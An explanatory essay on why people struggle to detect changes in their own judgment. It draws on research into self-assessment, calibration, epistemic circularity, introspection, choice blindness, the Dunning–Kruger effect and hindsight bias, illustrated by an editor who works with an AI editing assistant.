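# Why people misjudge changes in their own judgment

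## Why is it hard to judge a change in one's own judgment?

A person who tries to tell whether their judgment has changed has to use that judgment to do it. This is a kind of self-assessment, a person's own estimate of their ability, state or opinions, or of how these have changed. A driver makes one when she decides she is awake enough for another hour on the road, and a patient makes one when he tells his doctor that his memory is no worse than last year. Research in psychology and philosophy bears on the problem. Psychologists compare self-assessments with test scores, records and the opinions of people who know the person well. Philosophers have asked a related question, whether anyone can use a way of forming beliefs to show that the same way of forming beliefs is reliable.

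Suppose an editor has worked for a year with an AI system that proposes cuts and flags weak arguments, and she accepts or rejects each suggestion. To see whether this has affected her judgment, she rereads a manuscript she edited before the year began and another from last month, and concludes that her judgment is as sharp as ever. She may well be right, and a year of seeing good suggestions could even have improved it. But she would probably have reached the same conclusion if she had become worse at spotting bad sentences, because she would then overlook faults in last month's work that she would once have caught.

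### What a judgment of change requires

Judging a change in a mind requires a measurement of its present state, a baseline (a measurement or record made before the change) and a constant standard to apply to both. Similarly, checking whether a child has grown requires today's height, last year's pencil mark on the door frame and a ruler that has not stretched in between.

The editor's judgment supplies all three. Her reading of the present is her own opinion of last month's work. Her baseline also depends on her current judgment, because although the old manuscript exists on paper, she is assessing today how well she edited it. Her standard is her sense of what a well-edited page looks like, and that may have drifted too.

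A broken leg poses no such difficulty because the fracture doesn't affect the relevant faculties, which are the capacities people use to form judgments, such as memory, reasoning or attention. The person can feel that the leg will not take weight, remembers walking on it yesterday, and knows what a working leg does. Failing eyesight is an intermediate case. The person has to use the failing eyes to assess their current sight, but may still remember being able to read the street sign from the bus stop last spring.

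Grammar is a closer match to the editor's problem. Ehrlinger et al. (2008) point out that recognising a correct sentence, whether one's own or someone else's, takes the same knowledge of the rules as writing one. People without that knowledge therefore lack the means to notice the gap, and because they choose the answers that seem most reasonable to them, they tend to think they are doing well. Poor performers are also worse than competent ones at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. That finding compares different people, so it does not show what happens when one person's ability declines, though the reasoning extends easily to that case.

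Memory has the same problem even more plainly. *Subjective memory measures*, a review of questionnaires in which people rate their own memory, points out that respondents have to recall recent successes and failures to answer, which itself takes memory. A memory deficit can raise or lower the rating. People without a deficit can also misjudge their present state. In *The Mismeasure of Memory*, Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998) ran three experiments in which easy retrieval on a first task went with poorer recall on a later one. Participants took easy retrieval as a sign that they would remember later, so their predictions were badly wrong.

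Errors in the reading and errors in the baseline can combine. Suppose a perfect test would score someone's ability at 70 last year and 60 today. She notices nothing different and rates herself at 70 now. Looking back, she remembers having been at about 65. She perceives a gain of 5, when she has lost 10. With only the first mistake she would have perceived no change, and with only the second, a loss of 5. It takes both to turn a loss into a gain. In general:

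perceived change = true change + (error in today's rating − error in the remembered rating)

Here that is −10 + (10 − (−5)) = 5. A steady bias cancels out in this formula, so someone who has always overrated herself by 10 points, and still does, will see the loss of 10 exactly. The comparison is wrong when the error differs between the two ratings, and a change in the ability to judge is the kind of event that would make it differ.

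People's memory of their earlier judgment, which is their baseline for comparison, can also be wrong. *Implicit Theories and Context in Personal Recollection* discusses the psychologist Michael Ross's argument that people remember their earlier attitudes partly by applying a theory of how stable such attitudes are. An editor who believes that trained judgment does not fade may therefore base their memory of last year's judgment on their judgment now.

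College students are poor at reporting how much they have changed when asked directly. Bowman (2010), in *Can 1st-Year College Students Accurately Report Their Learning and Development?*, followed more than 3,000 American students through their first year. He compared the gains they said they had made with the gains measured over time, using both objective measures and the students' own ratings at each point. The correlations were small or virtually zero. Bowman proposed that the wording of the question matters most, since students may judge their present attributes tolerably well but be unable to say how those attributes have changed. His follow-up, *Validity of College Self-Reported Gains at Diverse Institutions*, found some differences between types of college, but no type where self-reported gains could substitute for measured growth. In a further study of his, described in The Cavalier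 Daily's *Seniors mistake cognitive gains* (2011), students took critical-thinking tests in their first and fourth years and reported larger gains than the tests showed.

These were ordinary students with no reason to suspect an impairment, so change can be hard to judge even without damage. Results from older adults point the same way, though less firmly. Sabatini, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2020), in *Higher Awareness of Positive and Negative Age-Related Changes*, studied 6,231 UK residents, aged 66 on average and without cognitive impairment. Those who perceived more losses with age had lower cognitive scores, but so did those who perceived more gains. *International relevance of two measures of awareness of age-related change (AARC)* examined a questionnaire of this kind among people over 50 and found that perceived losses in cognition had negligible or small correlations with test results.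 Their strongest correlation, 0.47, was with another self-report, the same people's opinion that their abilities had declined over ten years. The weak match with test results is only suggestive, because the tests measured people's current ability rather than how much it had changed.

### Confidence and accuracy

In psychology, metacognition means monitoring and judging one's own thinking, including how confident to be in an answer. When the editor marks a sentence as ambiguous and feels fairly sure about it, that feeling is metacognitive. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated person is 70% confident in each of many answers, about 70% of them are right.

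Suppose that before her year with AI, the editor made 100 corrections without help, felt 80% sure of each, and got 80 right. A year later, she makes another 100 without help, again feels 80% sure of each, and gets 65 right. Her accuracy has fallen but her confidence hasn't, so each correction feels the same as before. If her confidence had also fallen to 65%, her editing would be no better, but she would still be well calibrated and would have some sense of the decline. If she had instead gotten 95 right while still feeling 80% sure, she would have improved without noticing.

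A person's skill at a task doesn't determine how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Whether they notice a change in their judgment depends on whether their confidence changes along with their accuracy. Checking this requires scoring many of their answers against a key they did not write.

### Why feeling fine is weak evidence

Perhaps people can sometimes tell when something is wrong with them. But feeling fine is evidence that they are unimpaired only to the extent that people feel fine more often when unimpaired than when impaired. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why.

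Suppose there is a 30% chance that a woman's judgment is impaired, and that 90% of impaired people and 95% of unimpaired people would say they feel fine. Among 1,000 people like her, 270 of the 300 impaired people and 665 of the 700 unimpaired people would say so. Of those 935 people, 270, or about 29%, are impaired. Her sincere report that she feels fine therefore lowers the estimated chance that she is impaired by about one percentage point.

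Suppose she then takes a mediocre outside test, which 60% of impaired people and 10% of unimpaired people fail. If she fails it, the chance that she is impaired rises to 72%.

| Evidence | Unimpaired people who show it | Impaired people who show it | Chance of impairment afterwards (30% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels fine | 95% | 90% | 29% |
| Does not feel fine | 5% | 10% | 46% |
| Passes the outside test | 90% | 40% | 16% |
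| Fails the outside test | 10% | 60% | 72% |

The whole difference comes from the two middle columns. Impaired people are six times as likely as unimpaired people to fail the test, but the two groups feel fine at almost the same rate, so feeling fine is very weak evidence that someone is unimpaired. On the figures in the second row, feeling that something is off is better evidence and a reason to get checked, since it is twice as common among the impaired as among the unimpaired.

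Repetition does not help much either. If a person feels fine on thirty mornings in a row, whatever made her feel fine on the first is probably still affecting her on the last. If she treated the mornings as independent evidence, she would calculate that her chance of being impaired had fallen to about 8%, which is probably too low.

### Checking a source against itself

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel published an example of this mistake in 2000. Roxanne's car has a working fuel gauge, but she has no reason to believe that it works or that it doesn't. On the first day the gauge reads full. She concludes from this that the tank is full, notes that the reading matches the tank, and counts one success. The next day the gauge reads a quarter full, and she does the same. After ten days she has a perfect record and infers that the gauge is reliable.

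Roxanne's procedure is called bootstrapping. She left out an independent check, a test whose result does not depend on the thing being tested. Briesen's *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* gives the obvious example of a dipstick in the tank. Vogel used the story to criticize reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight and gauge are reliable, and her reasoning looks sound at each step, so reliabilism seems to imply that her conclusion is justified when it plainly is not.

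In *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, Cohen (2010) applies the dashboard problem to a person's own perception. A man who has no idea whether his colour vision works asks a friend to hold up coloured cards. The first looks red, so he judges that it is red and notes that his vision was right. He does the same with a second card that looks green, and he could continue indefinitely. Cohen objects that the man knew before he started that every card would count as a success. The editor who rereads her own pages and approves of her own corrections is in much the same position.

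Reasoning of this kind is epistemically circular because it defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that source. The term goes back to Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he argued that nobody can show perception, memory or reasoning to be reliable without relying on it at some point. The editor's problem is smaller, because a check on one faculty has to be independent only of that faculty and can rely on the rest of the mind. She can count her errors on a test using her eyesight and arithmetic, which she has no particular reason to doubt.

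What exactly is wrong with Roxanne's method? Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, answers that she could not lose. He calls an investigation of some claim "no-lose" when it meets three conditions:

1. At the start, the person has no justification for the claim.
2. She knows in advance that she will not end up with justification for denying it.
3. She knows in advance that if the claim is true, she will end up with justification for believing it.

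Titelbaum argues that a correct theory of justification should not let people gain support for a belief from a check that could only come out in its favour. In his example, a king hears from an unreliable source that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, using true ones if the rumour is true and inventing convincing ones if it is false. The jester's stories all happen to be true. The king still has no better grounds for believing the rumour, because he would have heard the same sort of stories if it were false. Titelbaum suggests that a check may be independent partly because the person could learn of an unfavourable result if there were one.

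Real self-checks are seldom quite this bad. The editor might reread her pages and dislike them. But her check is still close to no-lose because, as with the 95% and 90% figures, impairment makes an unfavourable result only slightly more likely.

Titelbaum restricts his principle to people who keep, throughout the investigation, the justification they began with. This excludes anyone whose memory or mental capacity may shrink along the way. His extreme case is Luke Skywalker, who plans to find out whether there is still good in his father by confronting him. If there is, Luke will know it by the end, but if there is not, he will be dead and have no evidence for anything. A person in mental decline faces a mild version of this, because she may forget the evidence against her or lose the ability to follow what it implies. The formal ban therefore does not strictly cover her, but she can still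 be kept from recognizing the decline by the decline itself.

Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, doubts that circularity itself is the problem. On his account, asking a questionable source about its own reliability is illegitimate only because trusting a questionable source about anything is illegitimate. Roxanne went wrong on the first day, when she believed the gauge about the fuel, and she only carried that error through the later steps. He also uses an example to show that a source's testimony about itself can carry some information. On an island, knights always answer correctly and fools answer at random. Carol meets an islander who is equally likely to be either, and asks him about a second islander, who is also equally likely to be either. If the first islander calls the second a knight, Carol should be 3/4 confident that the second is a knight. If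 the first calls himself a knight, she should be 2/3 confident that he is.

The gap comes from the direction of the mistakes. When a fool is wrong about someone else, he may overrate a fool or underrate a knight. When he is wrong about himself, he can only be overrating, so the false answers all pile up on the flattering side. That makes "I am a knight" somewhat less credible than praise for a stranger, and still better than nothing, since Carol began at 1/2. (Barnett leaves aside the ordinary human tendency to see oneself through rose-tinted glasses, which would widen the gap.)

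Barnett then suggests that people may be entitled to trust their own faculties, unlike a fuel gauge, without first establishing that they are reliable. If so, it may sometimes be legitimate to use a faculty to check itself. That seems plausible for someone with no particular reason to doubt the faculty, but it is much less help to someone who has such a reason. A man with a reason to distrust his colour vision cannot restore his trust by looking at the colours of things, because the doubt already covers all his beliefs about what colour they are. And on Barnett's own view, if the editor has grounds to question her verdicts on manuscripts, she has about equal grounds to question her verdict on herself.

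### When a faculty can catch its own errors

Self-checks do sometimes reveal a fault. The philosopher Keith DeRose, whom Barnett quotes, observed that a person could learn that a faculty is unreliable by using it, and the most likely way is by noticing inconsistency. If the man with the cards saw the same card as red, then green, then red again, he would know something was wrong without his friend's help. Cohen allows that stable colours therefore give him a little evidence that his colour vision is reliable. But they are no evidence against a systematic fault, such as red things always looking green, because such a fault would never produce a clash. For vision in general, the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that the relevant alternative to reliable vision is vision that errs at random, which people could detect because it would give them many conflicting beliefs. But according to the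 Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the relevant alternative may instead be vision that errs systematically, and people with vision like that would go on trusting it.

The editor could test her own judgment by marking a hundred sentences as sound or faulty, waiting until she has forgotten her marks, and marking the sentences again. If her errors are random and she is right 90% of the time, the two sets of marks should agree on about 82 sentences. If she is right 70% of the time, they should agree on about 58. A fall in agreement would therefore give her reason to suspect that her judgment had worsened, even without an answer key. But if she has come to accept a certain kind of weak phrase, she will accept it both times, and her marks will agree despite the error.

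People's ability to notice a decline also depends on how far it has spread. A person with a patchy memory but sound reasoning can work out from a missed appointment that she forgot it. In *Computational assessment of memory function in kidney transplant recipients and donors*, people rated their everyday memory on a four-point scale before taking a memory test. Their ratings were somewhat related to their scores, though older participants judged themselves less accurately. *Trajectories of Self-Awareness Across the Alzheimer's Disease Spectrum*, a systematic review, describes a study by Kuhn and colleagues in which heightened awareness of memory trouble appeared mainly in people who were still cognitively unimpaired, with scores above 27 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point screening test. Below that level, awareness declined as cognition did. If the pattern holds generally, people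 are best able to notice a decline while it is still slight.

People may need someone else to notice changes that they miss in themselves. In *Spouse-Appraised Memory Functioning Predicts Memory Decline Better Than Subjective Memory Complaints*, 3,583 older adults and their spouses rated the older adults' memory. The two ratings agreed only modestly (a correlation of about 0.21), and 29.5% of spouses reported some weakness, compared with 23.2% of the participants themselves. Among participants at genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease, the spouses' ratings predicted later decline better than the participants' own.

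## How well can people observe their own thinking?

People can observe their own thinking, which no one else can do for them. How much this helps depends on what they are looking for. When an editor cuts a paragraph, someone might ask her what was going through her mind, what made her cut it, or whether it was a good cut. These questions concern the contents, causes and quality of her thinking, and the evidence on introspection (observing one's own mind) differs for each. A change in her judgment could affect any of the three. She might attend to different things on the page, respond to different influences, or make worse cuts.

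### Explaining one's own choices

Psychologists have learned most about how well people can identify the causes of their judgments, because an experimenter can control what influences people and then ask them what did. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. In their best-known demonstration, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

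People also miss the influence of hints that help them. In a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to hold one and reach the other. One solution, which was hard to find, was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. Once people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Some participants had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, and all of them credited this hint instead, though it had not helped anyone. This makes it doubtful that the people who named the real hint had observed its effect.

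People also make the opposite mistake and report an influence that wasn't there. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from a novel in which a baby drowns. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

According to Nisbett and Wilson, when people are asked what caused their own response, they judge which causes are plausible, using theories they share with the people around them. If so, someone who never had the experience should give much the same answers. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file and rate her on four qualities. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her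 interview. The participants then said how each detail had affected their ratings, and observers who had not read the file guessed how such details would affect their own.

| Rating of the applicant | Correlation of participants' reports with the real effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
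| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The participants were right about what influenced their ratings of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the real effects. Both groups could draw on the common knowledge that good grades make a person seem intelligent. For the other ratings, the participants were as wrong as the observers and made similar errors. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a person's correct explanation of their own judgment should count as self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

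Their evidence has gaps, some of which they acknowledged. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The correlations in the table use group averages for only five details, so they are weak evidence of how well any one woman understood her own ratings.

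### When explanations are accurate

In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their claim so that no evidence could refute it, and had defined causes in a way that ruled out people's access to them. They also criticized the statistical tests. When they reanalysed the job-applicant data, they found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own mental processes. They recommended studying when people have such access instead of asking whether they have it.

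Part of the dispute is about what a participant could have observed. An experimenter discovers the effect of position by comparing many people's choices, while each shopper makes one choice and sees no pattern. Nihm, in *Self-reports on mental processes*, questioned whether people's failure to name the variable that an experimenter manipulated shows that they do not understand their own behaviour. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking study, argues that asking people about the causes of a decision is the wrong way to test how well they observe their own thinking. A shopper might be able to observe herself deciding but not what started the process. This defence doesn't help much with detecting a change in judgment, because she would need to know that something new was influencing her decisions.

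Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can reliably report information they were attending to, provided it is still in short-term memory. When asked about something they never attended to, people have to infer an answer, and Ericsson and Simon attributed the inaccurate reports in earlier research to such questions. The safest method is to have people think aloud while they work. If they are asked a general question after many trials, such as "How did you do these tasks?", they may piece together an answer from whatever they happen to recall.

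Detail also helps distinguish remembering from guessing. Someone who says only that she broke a problem into steps might be guessing, but she is probably remembering if she immediately names particular steps that fit the other evidence about how she solved it. Ericsson and Simon add that frequently repeated processes tend to become automatic, leaving few or no intermediate steps to report. An experienced editor may therefore have less to say about how she works than she did as a beginner, even if she now works better.

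Later research has supported introspection by Nisbett and Wilson's own standard, that people should explain their choices more accurately than observers can. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or pairs of films. A table described each option by nine features, such as a home's size or kitchen quality. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82.

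The researchers then showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers did worse, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had underestimated the participants, predicting on average a correlation of 0.44 for homes.

These conditions were favourable because the features were laid out in a table and the instructions told people to pay attention to how they were choosing. An item's position on a shop table is a very different kind of influence, since few shoppers would think to consider it. The study also measured how people had been choosing, but did not test whether they could tell that their way of choosing had changed. Morris and colleagues propose an experiment that would come closer to testing this, by using a subtle visual cue to alter how people choose and then checking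 whether they can say what changed.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In the studies so far, people knew what they had chosen and were unsure only why. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) tested whether people would notice if someone swapped their choice. An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and participants pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down, slid one across, and asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected.

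Participants noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 switched trials, or 13%. The total was no more than 26% even after counting every switch they identified, or might have identified, in interviews afterwards. They were no better at spotting switches between less similar faces, but having unlimited time to choose helped somewhat. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

Participants explained the switched choices about as confidently and in about as much detail as their real ones. Some gave reasons that applied only to the face they had not chosen, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. These are confabulations, explanations that people invent without realizing it. Others gave reasons that applied only to the original face, such as a smile when the woman in the photo they were holding looked solemn, so some trace of the real choice had survived. When the researchers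 described a hypothetical experiment with such a switch to participants who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have detected it.

The experiment relied on the participants' trust. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most would have spotted the switches immediately if asked to look for them. Their result therefore applies to people with no reason for suspicion, which probably includes most people whose judgment is slowly changing.

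Political opinions can be altered in a similar way, though they matter more to most people than a preference between two strangers' faces. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) surveyed voters in Malmö and Lund before Sweden's 2010 election. They asked for each person's voting intention and views on 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. While the participant filled in the form, the experimenter secretly prepared a set of answers favouring the other side, then stuck it over the original. Participants then had to justify some of the altered answers. For example, someone who had wanted a higher petrol tax might have to explain why it should be lower.

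Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers that they discussed. When they corrected one, they said they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one person suspected a trick. 92% accepted an overall score that put them on the opposite political side. Their voting intentions shifted in the same direction by an average of 15.9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, compared with 1.7 in a group with unaltered answers.

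Hall and colleagues describe 48% of the participants as willing to consider changing coalition. That figure includes 12% who were undecided both before and after, so only about a third of participants moved between left, right and undecided. Only 10% switched from firm support for one side to firm support for the other. Some may also have accepted the altered answers out of politeness, although many seemed surprised when they learned their answers had been altered.

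In two further experiments, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) found that people's political attitudes can change lastingly when they hold false beliefs about their earlier attitudes and confabulate reasons for them (*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*). People may come to hold an opinion they never held before by defending it as their own.

In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices an interviewer first helped the participant recall the moment of choosing and describe it in detail. With this help, participants detected 80% of the switches, a much more encouraging result. The researchers concluded that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with guidance. A more modest explanation is that describing the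 choice helped participants remember which face they had picked. They needed to know this to notice a switch, but they could know it without knowing why they had picked that face.

The Petitmengin result would fit a hypothesis that Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, calls internal inattentional blindness. The title refers to an experiment in which people busy with another task failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. Morris suggests that people likewise miss some of their own mental processes only because their attention is elsewhere, and that they could learn to notice these processes with training. He acknowledges that the evidence is mostly indirect, and much of it comes from patients' reports in therapy.

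### Reporting what is in one's mind

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a great deal about the contents of their minds. They agreed that a person knows what she is attending to and what sensations she is having, and knows more than an observer about her emotions and plans. They thought this knowledge helps explain why people also believe they can see the causes of their decisions. When an acquaintance of theirs was asked how he had remembered his mother's maiden name, he said that he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. He mistook this intermediate thought for the process of remembering.

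The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that even knowledge of contents is less reliable than it seems. *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008) argues that people make large mistakes about their current conscious experience, even when they attend to it carefully. For example, many people believe that they see a wide area clearly all at once. Anyone can test this by looking straight ahead and slowly bringing a playing card in from the edge of vision. The card has to come surprisingly close to the centre before its suit and value become clear. Emotions can be just as hard to judge. A man may sincerely deny that he is angry while his wife can see it in his face.

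The psychologist Russell Hurlburt defends a more careful kind of introspection, which he and Schwitzgebel debated in *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007). Hurlburt agrees that people's generalizations about their inner lives are often wrong, but he argues that his method lets them describe single moments accurately. A beeper sounds at random moments during the day, and the person notes what she was experiencing just before the beep. An interviewer goes through the notes with her soon afterwards, taking care not to suggest answers. Schwitzgebel remained doubtful, partly because there is rarely an independent check on such a report.

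Schwitzgebel's examples mostly concern what experience is like, such as how much of a scene looks clear. They give less reason to doubt plainer reports, such as the editor's statement that she was wondering whether a paragraph repeated the previous one. If she thinks aloud, a listener can also compare what she says with what she does next.

### Judging the quality of one's thinking

People are poor judges of how much insight they have into themselves. When Morris and colleagues asked participants about their self-insight in questionnaires, the answers did not predict how accurately they described their own choices. Confidence in a particular decision can be more informative, and the same researchers cite several studies in which it correlated with the quality of people's choices.

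The most famous claim about judging one's own performance comes from Justin Kruger and David Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). They tested students on humour, grammar and logic and asked them how they compared with others. On average, the bottom quarter did better than about 12% of people but thought they had done better than about 62%. Kruger and Dunning argued that, as already described for grammar, doing a task well takes the same skill as judging how well one has done it.

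Part of this pattern, now called the Dunning–Kruger effect, would appear even if poor performers knew themselves as well as anyone else. Test scores combine ability with luck, and the people with the lowest scores have, on average, had bad luck. If they took another test, their average would rise towards the middle, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Under standard assumptions,

average ability of people with a given score = overall average + reliability × (score − overall average)

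where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability. Suppose that the overall average is 50 and the reliability is 0.5. People who score 30 then have an average ability of 40. Now suppose that everyone knows their own ability exactly, but adds eight points out of vanity.

| Score on the first test | Average ability | Average self-estimate | Apparent error, against the first test | Error against the average score on a second test |
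|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 48 | +18 | +8 |
| 50 | 50 | 58 | +8 | +8 |
| 70 | 60 | 68 | −2 | +8 |

Low scorers on the first test seem to overrate themselves badly, and high scorers seem to underrate themselves slightly, when that same test is used to measure their error. Yet everyone in the example knows their own ability equally well and has the same tendency to overrate it. The difference between the groups disappears when one test sorts people into groups and a new test measures their error.

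Noise in the self-estimates can also contribute when people rate themselves in percentiles. Someone at the 5th percentile has little room to guess too low, so most of her possible errors are overestimates. If people have little idea where they rank and nearly all guess somewhat above the middle, those at the bottom will make the largest errors.

Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued in 2002 that regression, combined with a general tendency to rate oneself above average, could account for the original findings. Ehrlinger et al. corrected for the unreliability of the tests and still found large overestimates among the poorest performers. But such overestimates would remain if everyone were about equally bad at judging their rank, so they don't show that poor performers have a special deficit. In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski looked for that deficit in people's estimates of their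 own intelligence. If low scorers had less insight, their estimates should have been more scattered, but the researchers found little sign of this.

Kruger and Dunning also tested what happens when the same person's skill changes. They gave some students a short lesson in logic. Afterward, the weakest performers judged their earlier answers more accurately and lowered their opinion of their own ability. Gaining a skill can therefore reveal earlier mistakes, but the experiment did not test whether losing a skill hides new ones.

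People also tend to think they are less biased than others. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this the bias blind spot in 2002, after finding that people considered themselves less prone to a range of biases than the average American. One explanation is that people introspect to look for bias in themselves, and find none because most biases leave nothing to observe. The shoppers, for example, could have searched their minds for an effect of position and honestly reported finding none.

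### Which self-reports to trust

The editor's most trustworthy report would be one she gave while working, about what she was paying attention to. If she recorded herself thinking aloud over a manuscript today and again in a year, the recordings might show that she had stopped checking whether each example supported its point, even if she had never noticed stopping. Her account of how she weighs features she deliberately compares, such as clarity and length, also deserves some trust. She should be much less sure of her explanation for a particular cut, especially if a colleague who had never seen the manuscript would have guessed the same reason. Her confidence about whether her cuts have become better or worse may carry some information, but she would need to have the cuts scored to know how much.

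## How accurately do people remember what they used to think?

Few people record what they think, so those who wonder whether their judgment has changed usually compare their present opinions with the ones they remember. But these memories can shift towards what they now know or believe. This is a bigger problem than forgetting, because people often know when they have forgotten something and are less likely to notice that a memory has changed. Psychologists have studied this shift most closely in hindsight bias, the tendency of people who have learned an outcome to overestimate how likely they had thought it was, or would have thought it was.

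### Knowing how things turned out

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) had students in Israel read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimate the likelihood of four outcomes based on the passage. Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Those who had also read that the British won gave it 57%. Other groups read that the Gurkhas had won, or that the war had ended in one of two kinds of stalemate, and each group rated the outcome it had read about as more likely than the uninformed students did. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. Reporting an outcome raised its average estimate every time, by 10.8 percentage points overall, even though most of the reports were false.

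The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. According to the passage, the British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

Raising an estimate after learning an outcome can be reasonable. Suppose someone draws two red and two blue balls from an urn, putting each one back, and then draws another blue. She should now think blue is more likely than she did before the fifth draw. The mistake is failing to notice that her estimate has changed. Fischhoff tested for this in a second experiment, in which he gave new students the outcomes but told them to answer as if they did not know them. Their estimates for the reported outcomes were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't known, so trying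 to ignore the outcome had removed very little of its effect. In a third experiment, students who knew the outcome also overestimated how likely it had seemed to students who did not.

Those students were imagining what they would have thought. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested whether people misremember what they did think, using President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before each trip, students estimated the chances of 15 possible events, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing to a joint space programme. Between two weeks and several months after the trip, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their estimates, and then to say which events they believed had happened.

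About three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving events they thought had happened a higher chance than they actually gave. The proportion was 67% among those who waited two weeks and 84% among those who waited three to six months. The pattern was much weaker for events students thought had not happened. There, 57% mostly remembered giving a lower chance than they actually gave, which could easily be due to chance. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that people may pay less attention to things that don't happen.

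A line the researchers fitted to the typical answers shows roughly how large the error was. A student who had originally given an event a 20% chance would remember giving it about 61% if she thought it had happened, and about 20% if she thought it had not. These figures are rough, since a few points on the line rest on five or fewer judgments. But the students had clearly forgotten many of their surprises. By their own account, 10% of the events they had given no chance at all had happened, yet they remembered almost no occasion when something they had thought unlikely came true.

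### Three kinds of hindsight bias

People who say "I knew it all along" can mean several things. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, distinguish three components:

- **Memory distortion:** a person misremembers the judgment she made ("I said it would happen").
- **Inevitability:** she believes that events could hardly have gone otherwise ("It had to happen").
- **Foreseeability:** she believes that she personally could have predicted the outcome ("I knew it would happen").

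Suppose an editor notes that a first novel has a 40% chance of selling well, and it does. She might later remember having said 60%, a memory distortion she could detect by checking her note. Or she might remember the 40% correctly and still feel that such a well-timed book was bound to succeed. If she also feels that she saw this coming, she will probably think better of her judgment than one success warrants.

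In an experiment by Amy Bradfield and Gary Wells, which Roese and Vohs describe, hearing that a single guess was correct raised people's opinion of their own ability. Participants watched a video about a couple, learned that one of the two had had an affair, and guessed which. The researchers told some participants that they had guessed correctly. These participants were more likely to say that they had paid close attention and found the judgment easy, and they later rated themselves as better at understanding people in general.

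Some studies find less hindsight bias after a failure than after a success, and others find more. Roese and Vohs suggest that the difference depends partly on who controlled the outcome. People tend to say they could never have foreseen a setback at work, which spares them blame, but someone who only watched her side lose an election can flatter herself by claiming she knew it would. If so, the editor may believe that she foresaw a rival publisher's flop but could not have foreseen her own.

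### How large is the effect?

Hindsight bias is modest on average. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found that knowing an outcome raised estimates of its likelihood by 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. With a difference of 0.39, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher estimate than about 65% of people who do not.

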